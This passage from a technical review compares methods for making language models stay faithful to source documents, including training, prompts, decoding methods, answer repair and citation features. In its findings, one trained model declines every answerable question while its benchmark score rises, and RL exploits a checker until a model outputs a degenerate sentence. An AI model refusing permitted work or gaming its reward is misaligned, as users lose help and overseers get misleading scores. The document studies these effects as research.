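An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. Wu and colleagues tried this, then added a method called RESET, short for Rejection Sampling for Continued Self-instruction Tuning. It has four steps:

1. The model trained on the mixture writes several answers to each of a sample of training prompts, with varying amounts of randomness.
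2. Automatic judges score every answer.
3. For each prompt, a program keeps the answer with the highest total score.
4. The model trains briefly on 8,000 of these answers.

The total score is

score = task + 2 · aim

where "task" measures the match with the reference answer, and "aim" is faithfulness if the prompt has a source and instruction following otherwise. Suppose one summary scores 0.35 for the task and 0.60 for faithfulness, and another scores 0.30 and 0.90. Their totals are 1.55 and 2.10, so the model trains on the second.

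The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B. The first two columns of scores measure faithfulness, and none of the training included the Wikipedia summaries.

| Further training | News summaries | Wikipedia summaries | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Grounded tasks only | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of data | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both, then RESET | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
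| Both, then RESET with 2,000 selected answers | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In the last version, the researchers sampled more answers to choose from and used a weaker model to judge instruction following. Fewer, more carefully selected examples worked at least as well.

Wu and colleagues describe mixing the data as far from ideal, but it recovered 0.26 of the 0.30 points that Vicuna had lost on following instructions, with little loss of faithfulness. The further gains from RESET are harder to interpret because similar automatic scores were used to select the training answers and to measure the results, and no people rated the results. Pham and colleagues found that using a checker to choose the best of several answers tends to favor copied text, so copying may account for some of the improvement on summaries.

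### Has the trade-off shrunk?

Zhang and colleagues tested for similar damage in October 2026, after using RL to teach three newer models when to answer from a source and when to decline. They measured instruction following with IFEval, a set of requests that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The table gives scores before and after the training, which used pairs of sufficient and insufficient sources. MMLU-Pro is the broad set of exam questions mentioned earlier, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

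| Model | IFEval | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9 → 77.8 | 33.4 → 38.0 | 36.1 → 36.6 | 29.3 → 30.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.0 → 74.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 29.7 → 29.1 | 31.8 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.8 → 83.6 | 79.8 → 81.4 | 34.9 → 31.0 | 44.4 → 41.4 |

Instruction following improved slightly, and so did mathematics for two of the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training does not affect general capabilities. That seems too strong for Qwen3-4B, which lost almost four points on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions. (The version of GPQA they used has only 198 questions, so the drops there could easily be noise.)

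Learning to decline may be part of the reason. The habit could plausibly carry over to exam questions, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. In the runs that varied the share of training sources containing the answer, all three models scored lowest on MMLU-Pro when no source contained it and highest when every source did. Qwen3-4B scored 30.9 and 35.7, respectively.

IFEval also misses serious damage. When Qwen3-4B was trained only on sources without the answer, it declined all the single-passage questions in the benchmark, even when the source contained the answer. Its IFEval score still rose to 84.6. IFEval checks instructions such as writing a requested number of words, so a model can evidently score well on it and still be useless for answering questions about a document.

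The loss of helpfulness that Wu and colleagues found has therefore probably shrunk, but the two studies are only roughly comparable because Zhang and colleagues used newer models, RL instead of imitation, and a much narrower test of instruction following. The factuality rewards described earlier offer a closer comparison, because a judge model rated everyday answers. The binary reward hardly changed the ratings, while a continuous one lowered them sharply. The loss of helpfulness seems to depend more on the reward than on the aim of being faithful.

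Other tests of lost ability also give mixed results. Half of CANOE's training passages contained false statements, which might have damaged the models' knowledge. When Si and colleagues asked the trained models factual questions without a passage, the models' accuracy held up. But when Rentschler and Roberts added a reward for support, their model's average accuracy on ordinary reading questions was slightly lower than without it.

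Instruction training still seems to make models less likely to follow a source. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions, using prompts that contradict what the models have learned. The base models generally followed the prompt at least as often as the tuned ones, although the smallest Llama gave mixed results. Zahraei and colleagues similarly found that preference training makes models more likely to override a source. Following the prompt less often isn't always worse, since the prompt may be wrong.

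### Accurate citations and useful answers

A model can follow instructions perfectly and still write answers that readers don't find useful. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that answer with citations. People rated how useful each answer seemed, then checked its citations. The table shows the averages. BLEU measures how closely supported statements matched the cited text.

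| Search engine | Citations that support their sentence (%) | Sentences fully supported (%) | Similarity to cited text (BLEU) | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7 | 68.7 | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Engines with more accurate citations seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.96) and stayed closer to the wording of their sources (0.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both. For example, given an Oxford entrance exam question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it had found, so its citations were accurate but its answer was about the wrong subject.

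These correlations are weak evidence because each compares only four engines. Removing Bing Chat changes the correlation between accurate citations and copying from positive to about −0.4. The engines' usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Perplexity had the largest share of fully supported sentences and the second-highest usefulness rating, so support and usefulness didn't always conflict.

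### How quickly can readers check an answer?

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* provides a cleaner comparison, because most of its answers start from the same quotes. The study used 480 questions, including web searches, requests for explanations a third-grader could understand, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and medical questions. GPT-4 first wrote an answer made mostly of word-for-word quotes. It then rewrote that answer as a paraphrase with the same information, a condensed answer that could omit details and draw conclusions but add nothing, and a free answer that could add information.

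The researchers also tested plain extracts, GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards by a Google tool, and the 2024 version of Google's Gemini, bringing the total to seven systems. Thirty-one annotators first rated how useful each answer seemed. The researchers then timed how long the annotators took to decide whether the citations supported everything in a sentence. To allow for differences in reading speed, they divided each time by that annotator's average for quoted sentences. No annotator checked two versions of an answer to the same question.

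The shares of supported sentences below come from the study's counts of citation failures:

| Kind of answer | Words | Sentences fully supported by citations (%) | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89 | 1.33 |
| Condensed | 33 | 85 | 1.90 |
| Free | 38 | 76 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17 | 1.00 |

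Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, even though both gave the same information. The threefold difference mentioned earlier was between quoted sentences and those from GPT-4 with citations added afterwards. With a quote, a reader only has to make sure that the context doesn't change its meaning, whereas a paraphrase requires comparing the claims themselves. (The guidelines assured annotators that every quote matched its source exactly. A reader without this assurance would have to check the wording too.)

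Condensed answers were 42% shorter than quoted ones but took about as long or longer to check in full. This comparison includes only answers with a citation for every sentence, so it may leave out those that were hardest to check.

Readers found quoted answers less useful for reasons mostly unrelated to faithfulness. Many were too long, used language that didn't suit the reader, or gave the relevant facts without answering the question. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer described each film and its director but never answered yes or no. The condensed answer began with "No" and named the two directors and their nationalities.

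When the quoted answer fell short of the top usefulness rating, the paraphrase reached it 65% of the time and the condensed answer 90% of the time. Condensing therefore fixed most of these shortfalls while lowering the share of fully supported sentences by only five points. Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as the condensed ones, although citations fully supported only 17% of its sentences. Most of the rest had no citation, so the low figure reflects how Gemini cited more than whether it invented anything.

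In both studies, people rated usefulness before they checked the citations, and an invented detail can make an answer seem more useful. People may also care about more than how useful an answer seems. In a separate survey of 200 people, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, for which they wanted to know the source of the information.

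### Is the trade-off inherent?

Let h(y) be how helpful an answer y is to a particular request, and let S be the set of answers that the source fully supports. The part of the cost that no training can remove is

inherent cost = (highest h(y) for any y) − (highest h(y) for y in S)

Restricting a model to answers that the source fully supports can't make its best possible answer more helpful, because the restriction only removes options. It makes no difference when one of the best answers is fully supported, as should be the case for most summaries. If someone asks how long a climb took and the source leaflet doesn't give the duration, the restriction makes the best possible answer less helpful, provided the person would accept a correct answer from elsewhere.

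The loss that Wu and colleagues measured on open-ended requests most likely comes from narrow training data, since the model spent a whole stage imitating short answers about documents. A conflict between faithfulness and helpfulness can't explain the loss, because a request for a birthday poem, for example, has no source, so being faithful doesn't rule out any answer. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, because the same 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on both aims after training on mixed data.

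Rewarding only one kind of answer can do similar damage. A model trained by Si and colleagues learned to copy fragments because they rewarded only its short answers. Also rewarding long answers to the same questions prevented this. GPT-4o's ratings of the model's long answers to questions about passages rose from 39.2 before training to 65.5, and the share of answers with no unsupported statements also rose.

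Usefulness and faithfulness can improve together. In one example, a user asked what Greeks say when they break plates. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B replied that the passages didn't mention it. After training, it found a passage about a sitcom character who breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be the phrase. Authored-sentence credit also reduced unsupported sentences without making judges like the answers less overall, which is further evidence that the two goals don't have to conflict.

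Some loss of helpfulness will probably remain even with better training. A model that must rely on a source can't supply information the source lacks. A sentence that combines three passages will also take longer to check than a quote, even if it is accurate. But the largest losses in these studies seem to come from the data and the rewards.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by measuring, without a model, how much helpfulness is inherently lost when an answer must stay faithful to its source. For each request, skilled writers would write the most helpful answer they could using only the source, and another with no such restriction. Raters would learn which statements the source doesn't support, then rate how helpful each answer is. The gap between the ratings would estimate the inherent loss.

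Researchers would then train copies of one model in four ways, using either narrow or varied data and rewarding either support alone or both support and usefulness. They would keep the checker and the amount of training the same. The important results would be on requests where the writers' restricted answers were as good as their unrestricted ones. If the copy trained on varied data with both rewards still became less helpful on these requests as it became more faithful, narrow data and one-sided rewards could not fully explain the loss. If the loss disappeared on these requests and remained only where the restricted writers also did worse, the rest of the trade-off would come from training.

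## What improves faithfulness without a new reward?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. A developer can also check the answers, attach citations and, if the model is open, change how it picks each word. These methods don't need a new reward, so they avoid the kind of training that made some models less helpful. But several of them still encourage copying, and some that worked well in 2023 do little for newer models.

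### Prompts

The simplest prompt tells the model to answer only from the source. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On passages with planted falsehoods, where a faithful model gives the passage's answer, it raised the average score from 60.3 to 62.5. On ordinary passages it made no difference. It may help larger models more, since it raised Llama-3.1-70B's average over both kinds of passage from 68.9 to 73.4. As described earlier, a similar instruction greatly improved GPT-4o's summaries but still failed on some disputed claims.

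Another approach is to ask the model for quotes before it answers. Anthropic's current guidance, *Reduce hallucinations*, recommends this for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. In its example, Claude reviews a privacy policy. It first extracts numbered, word-for-word quotes, or writes "No relevant quotes found" if there are none, and then bases its analysis only on those quotes. This probably helps because the model can draw on a short list of evidence instead of searching a long document while it writes.

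Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement. The model can also invent a quote, and Anthropic's older guide, *Minimizing hallucinations*, warned that this was more likely with documents under 300 words. A program can catch an invented quote by searching the document for it. It's much harder to catch a real quote that leaves out an exception on the next page, and the model will then analyse the quote as if the exception didn't exist.

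"According to" prompts work even when the model isn't given a document. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added instructions such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia" to get models to repeat more of what they had memorised from it. They measured this with QUIP, which Quote-Tuning later used. ChatGPT's QUIP score on Natural Questions rose from 32.8 to 37.0, and its accuracy rose by one point. Asking for information from Reddit instead lowered QUIP to 26.5, so the model was responding to the source named in the prompt, not just to a longer prompt.

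Across the larger models, the Wikipedia prompt raised QUIP by 5% to 105% in relative terms. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gained 17.6% on requests for simple explanations. Small models gained nothing or got worse.

More quotation tends to go with fewer errors, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Weller and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found hallucinations in 20% of the answers with QUIP scores below 25% and in 6% of those above 75%. But when they asked one model to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires, "Remember, only you can…", it answered "remember" and explained human memory in phrases from Wikipedia. When the relevant article is available, it is better to put it in the prompt, since the model then doesn't have to recall it.

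A third kind of prompt presents the source as someone's opinion. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, put the passage after "Bob said" and ended the question with "in Bob's opinion?" A model can answer a question about the world from memory, but it needs the passage to answer one about Bob's opinion. One altered passage named Bosco as the performer of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 gave the true answer, "Lady Gaga", with an ordinary prompt but answered "Bosco" with the opinion prompt.

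Their main measure was

memorisation ratio = memorised answers ÷ (memorised answers + passage's answers)

For GPT-3.5, the opinion prompt cut this ratio from 35.2% to 11.0%, and adding an instruction to read the passage cut it to 9.1%. Adding worked examples with false passages cut it to 3.0%. But worked examples with ordinary passages raised the ratio to 53.3% when used with the ordinary prompt, perhaps because the model could have answered those examples without reading the passages.

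The opinion prompt also helped GPT-3.5 decline questions that the documents didn't answer. It correctly chose "I don't know" for 83.3% of them, up from 30.6%, and still answered all the answerable ones. With the opinion prompt, the instruction and three worked examples, Llama-2-7B declined 91.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones was only 43.5%, compared with 88.7% for a plain prompt without examples.

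These large gains may not carry over to current models or to real documents. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of making models use their sources better, on 11 models ranging from GPT2-XL to GPT-4.1. For prompting, the researchers chose from 12 prompts per dataset. On short artificial statements that contradicted known facts, prompting brought every model close to a perfect score. On more realistic questions and fact-checking tasks, the average gain over all kinds of source was near zero, though prompting rarely made results much worse.

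### Changing how the model picks each word

Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it, and favours words that the source makes more probable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, score each possible next word y as

score(y) = (1 + α) · log p(y | source, question) − α · log p(y | question)

where α sets the strength of the contrast. With α = 0, the model writes as usual. With α = 1, the probability of each word is proportional to its probability with the source, squared, divided by its probability without the source.

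In one of their examples, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older LLaMA model still answers that it has won twice. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Without the source | With the source | After CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

"Two" scores 0.60² ÷ 0.90 = 0.4 and "Three" scores 0.40² ÷ 0.10 = 1.6, which gives the probabilities in the last column. The source had made "Three" four times as probable, but still less probable than "Two". CAD amplifies that increase.

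The same calculation can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Lee, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a passage saying that the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team "owns the two longest winning streaks", the longest being 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, the model answered "111" without CAD and "two" with it. Suppose "111" had a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.7 with it, because the passage also made "two" more likely. CAD would then give "two" a 62% chance, even though the passage and the model's stored knowledge both supported 111.

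CAD produced large gains on the models of 2023. With it, LLaMA-30B gave the altered passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. But FLAN-T5, which was instruction-tuned, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

On the six newer models, CAD raised the score on false passages by 7.8 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.1. At twice the strength, it lowered the score on ordinary passages by 7.7 points. With OLMo-2-13B, the average over both kinds of passage fell from 68.6 to 60.1. CAD in its original form is therefore a poor default for current models, since most documents people use don't contradict what the model learned in training.

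Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, trace part of the problem to what CAD removes. Taking away the passage also removes the instruction to use it. The researchers changed these one at a time, and found that replacing the passage affected the model's words 22 times as much as reversing the instruction (the median over six models). But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge. Their method therefore uses two separate contrasts:

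score = ℓ + 1.0 · (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 · (ℓ − ℓ_E)

Here ℓ is a word's log-probability with the full prompt, ℓ_D is the same with an instruction to ignore the passage, and ℓ_E is the same with an unrelated passage. The larger weight goes to the contrast that has little effect on ordinary passages. This raised scores by 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. It made 3.7% of the correct answers on ordinary passages wrong, compared with 7.1% for CAD. However, the model has to process three prompts instead of one. Like CAD, the method also needs the probability of every possible next word, which chatbot users don't have.

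Lookahead decoding asks what each word would lead to. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, had BART finish the summary from each candidate word, scored the finished summary against the article, and added that score to the word's own:

score(word) = log p(summary so far, including the word) + w · faithfulness(finished summary)

where w is the weight on faithfulness. If the most probable word would lead to an invented detail, the model can choose another before it writes the detail.

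Raters found 56.5% of the lookahead summaries on XSum free of factual errors, compared with 43.5% for ordinary beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and expands the most probable. This was a relative rise of 29.9%, while a measure of how freely the summaries reworded the article fell by 7.3%. Some increase in copying is unsurprising, because the faithfulness score measured how closely the summary's words matched the article's. Raters also found the lookahead summaries the most informative of five kinds. On news articles with bullet-point highlights, the share of summaries free of factual errors was already 98.0% with beam search and reached 98.5% with lookahead.

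Lookahead is slow because it finishes a draft for every candidate word. It took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 seconds for always taking the most probable word. Wan and colleagues reduced this to 0.49 seconds by training a new copy of the model to imitate the lookahead summaries. The copy kept a little over half of the improvement on one checker. BART has only 406 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

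An easier recommendation from the same period was to reduce randomness. In the same ratings, 45.0% of summaries were faithful when the model always took the most probable word, compared with 32.0% when it sampled. But Qwen3's developers advise against always taking the most probable word, so this recommendation doesn't suit every current model.

### Choosing and repairing answers

A developer can also generate several answers and keep the one that a checker scores as best supported. Wan and colleagues did this with ten candidates from beam search, and the share of faithful XSum summaries rose from 43.5% to 49.5%, though with only 200 articles, chance could explain some of the gain. Choosing by a single checker often raised that checker's score but lowered the others, so they combined several checkers, weighted to match human judgments.

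Selecting the best of several samples is less likely than RL to exploit a checker's mistakes. If a model writes a certain answer with probability p, picking the best of n samples returns that answer with probability at most n · p, because at least one of the samples has to be that answer. If the checker wrongly scores an empty answer highly, but the answer appears only once in 10,000 samples, picking the best of 8 returns it at most 8 times in 10,000. RL has no such limit, because it can reinforce the answer at every step until it becomes the usual one, as happened when Llama-3.1-8B learned to write "A song was released."

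Selection still favours copying, as Pham and colleagues found. Suppose again that the source supports 98% of copied sentences and 90% of those in the model's own words. A five-sentence answer then has a 90% chance of a perfect score if it is copied and a 59% chance if it is in the model's own words. If the model writes half its answers each way and a program picks one of the perfect ones at random, it will pick a copied answer about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues wanted more copying, so they chose the best of 32 answers by quoting score.

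Majority voting, which keeps the most common answer, doesn't help when a model reliably prefers its stored knowledge. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that voting over three answers tripled the number of tokens processed and improved the average score by about 0.2 points. Anthropic suggests comparing several outputs for inconsistencies, which can catch random slips but not a memorised answer that the model gives every time.

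It works much better to check the first answer and repair it only if the source doesn't support it. Accept-or-Repair, the method from *Accept or Repair*, goes through these steps:

1. The model answers normally.
2. If the answer's words appear together in the passage, the program keeps it.
3. If not, the model answers again with CAD, then, if necessary, with a contrast against an instruction to ignore the passage. The program returns the first replacement that appears in the passage.
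4. The program also has the model answer without the passage, and rejects any replacement that repeats this answer when the passage favours another.

The table gives averages over the same six models. The last column is the number of tokens processed, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | False passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
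| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| CAD with the instruction | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Accept-or-Repair avoids CAD's main failure because it leaves most good answers alone. On ordinary passages, it turned only 4 of 24,639 correct first answers into errors. Most of the benefit remains without contrastive decoding. When the researchers replaced both repairs with new samples under the stricter instruction, the scores were 67.9 and 75.8, which was still better on average than any of the simpler methods.

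Matching words was a better test than asking the model to check itself or using an entailment classifier. On NQ-Swap, one of the sets with false passages, it flagged 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original fact, while the other two tests flagged about 55%. But NQ-Swap suits word matching unusually well because it replaces the true answer in each passage with another name, so a memorised answer almost never appears in the passage.

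Like QUIP, word matching handles paraphrases and spliced phrases poorly, so it suits names, dates and other short answers. For longer text, Anthropic suggests having Claude write a draft, look for a quote that supports each claim, and remove any claim without one. This depends on the model recognising its own mistakes. In *CUB*, Hagström and colleagues had copies of a model judge whether the source was relevant and whether the answer followed it, then correct the answer. This clearly helped when the source was irrelevant, but did little when the source contained the answer or contradicted what the model knew.

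A separate checker may do better. The probes described earlier reduced false claims far more when they also monitored answers and chose among corrections than when they served only as a training reward. However, removing claims can leave an answer that is fully supported but omits something the reader needs, as rewards for support often did.

### Citations to exact passages

Some interfaces attach a citation to each part of an answer. With Anthropic's *Citations* feature, the model writes references in a standard format, and the system converts them into locations in the documents and extracts the cited text. The model can't misquote this text because it doesn't retype it. Anthropic describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". It also reports better precision and recall than with prompting for citations, and Anthropic's *Cite your sources* now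 recommends the feature over a prompt that asks for quotes first.

A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim. A model could write that Hillary and Tenzing climbed without bottled oxygen and cite the leaflet's sentence about the Tibetan side. That sentence is real and would be quoted exactly, but it has nothing to do with oxygen. In the 2023 test of search engines described earlier, many citations didn't support their sentences. Valid pointers also don't guarantee that every claim has a citation or that the document is right.

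The programmer Simon Willison points out that exact quotes let users confirm that the text came from the documents, and calls this "relatively robust protection" against invented details. That is fair for users who compare the citations with the claims, but for others a citation may only make an unsupported claim look more credible. Willison also notes that the developer still has to find the relevant documents.

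OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* guide describes a more manual approach, in which the developer decides what the model can cite, labels that material clearly and tells the model how to format the references. The developer should also use a program to check that every reference leads to a real passage.

### Training on realistic mistakes

Training a model to be faithful doesn't always require a reward. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces RHIO, a method that teaches a model to tell faithful answers from its own typical mistakes.

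RHIO gets the mistakes by switching off some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. It targets retrieval heads, which mainly copy information from the prompt. Switching off 100 of these in Llama-2-7B reduced its faithfulness score on long answers from 80.1 to 35.6, while switching off other heads at random had no significant effect. The mistakes also resembled the model's natural ones. For example, 36% were fabrications, compared with 40% in the intact model's unfaithful answers.

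The training data pairs each question and its documents with a good answer and one from the damaged model. A marker before each answer labels it as faithful or unfaithful, and the model learns to imitate both kinds:

loss = −log p(good answer | faithful marker, question, documents) − log p(bad answer | unfaithful marker, question, documents)

In use, the model always gets the faithful marker. RHIO also contrasts the word probabilities under the two markers, using a weak version of CAD's formula (α = 0.2).

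The table shows the average share of statements that MiniCheck found supported, over five sets of questions:

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Good and bad answers, with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| The same, plus the contrast | 82.4 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o scored 82.3. Realistic mistakes were important. The smaller model trained with markers scored only 73.4 when the bad answers had swapped names, and 76.4 when they were written on request. Using the damaged model's answers as the rejected half of DPO pairs also improved faithfulness on four of the five sets for the smaller model and all five for the larger.

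Human annotators found 87.5% of the larger RHIO model's output fully supported, compared with 76.8% for the model trained only on good answers and 86.5% for GPT-4o. They rated its completeness at 3.8 out of 5, above the 3.2 for the model trained only on good answers but below GPT-4o's 4.2. On one set of questions, RHIO included fewer of the expected claims than ordinary fine-tuning did (42.8% compared with 47.7%). It may also encourage copying, since retrieval heads work by copying. The main tests used Llama-2, a model from 2023, so they don't show whether RHIO would help a stronger model. They also used only documents that contained the answer, so they don't show whether RHIO would teach a model to decline when the answer is missing.

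The final table compares the methods. "False" and "ordinary" refer to the passages in the tests on six open models.

| Method | Extra cost | Measured gain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes before the answer | Longer output | No figures from Anthropic | Invented or incomplete quotes |
| "According to" prompt | Almost none | 5% to 105% more wording from Wikipedia, larger models only | Quotes that don't answer the question |
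| Opinion prompt | Almost none | Memorisation ratio cut from 35.2% to 11.0% in GPT-3.5 | Small models with worked examples decline too often |
| Instruction to use only the source | 3% more tokens | +2.2 false, 0.0 ordinary | Often too weak to override stored knowledge |
| CAD | 18% more tokens | +7.8 false, −2.1 ordinary | Breaks correct answers |
| Two separate contrasts | Two extra prompts to process | +7.2 false, +0.8 ordinary | Needs access to word probabilities |
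| Lookahead | About eight times as slow | Faithful XSum summaries up from 43.5% to 56.5% | Too slow for many uses |
| Best of ten candidates | Ten candidates and their checks | Faithful XSum summaries up from 43.5% to 49.5% | Favours copying |
| Accept-or-Repair | 71% more tokens | +12.5 false, +2.3 ordinary | Word matching suits only short answers |
| Citation interface | Slightly more input tokens | Pointers always valid | The passage may not support the claim |
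| RHIO | Training, plus a second prompt to process | Support up from 73.0% to 82.4% in Llama-2-7B | Can leave out relevant information |
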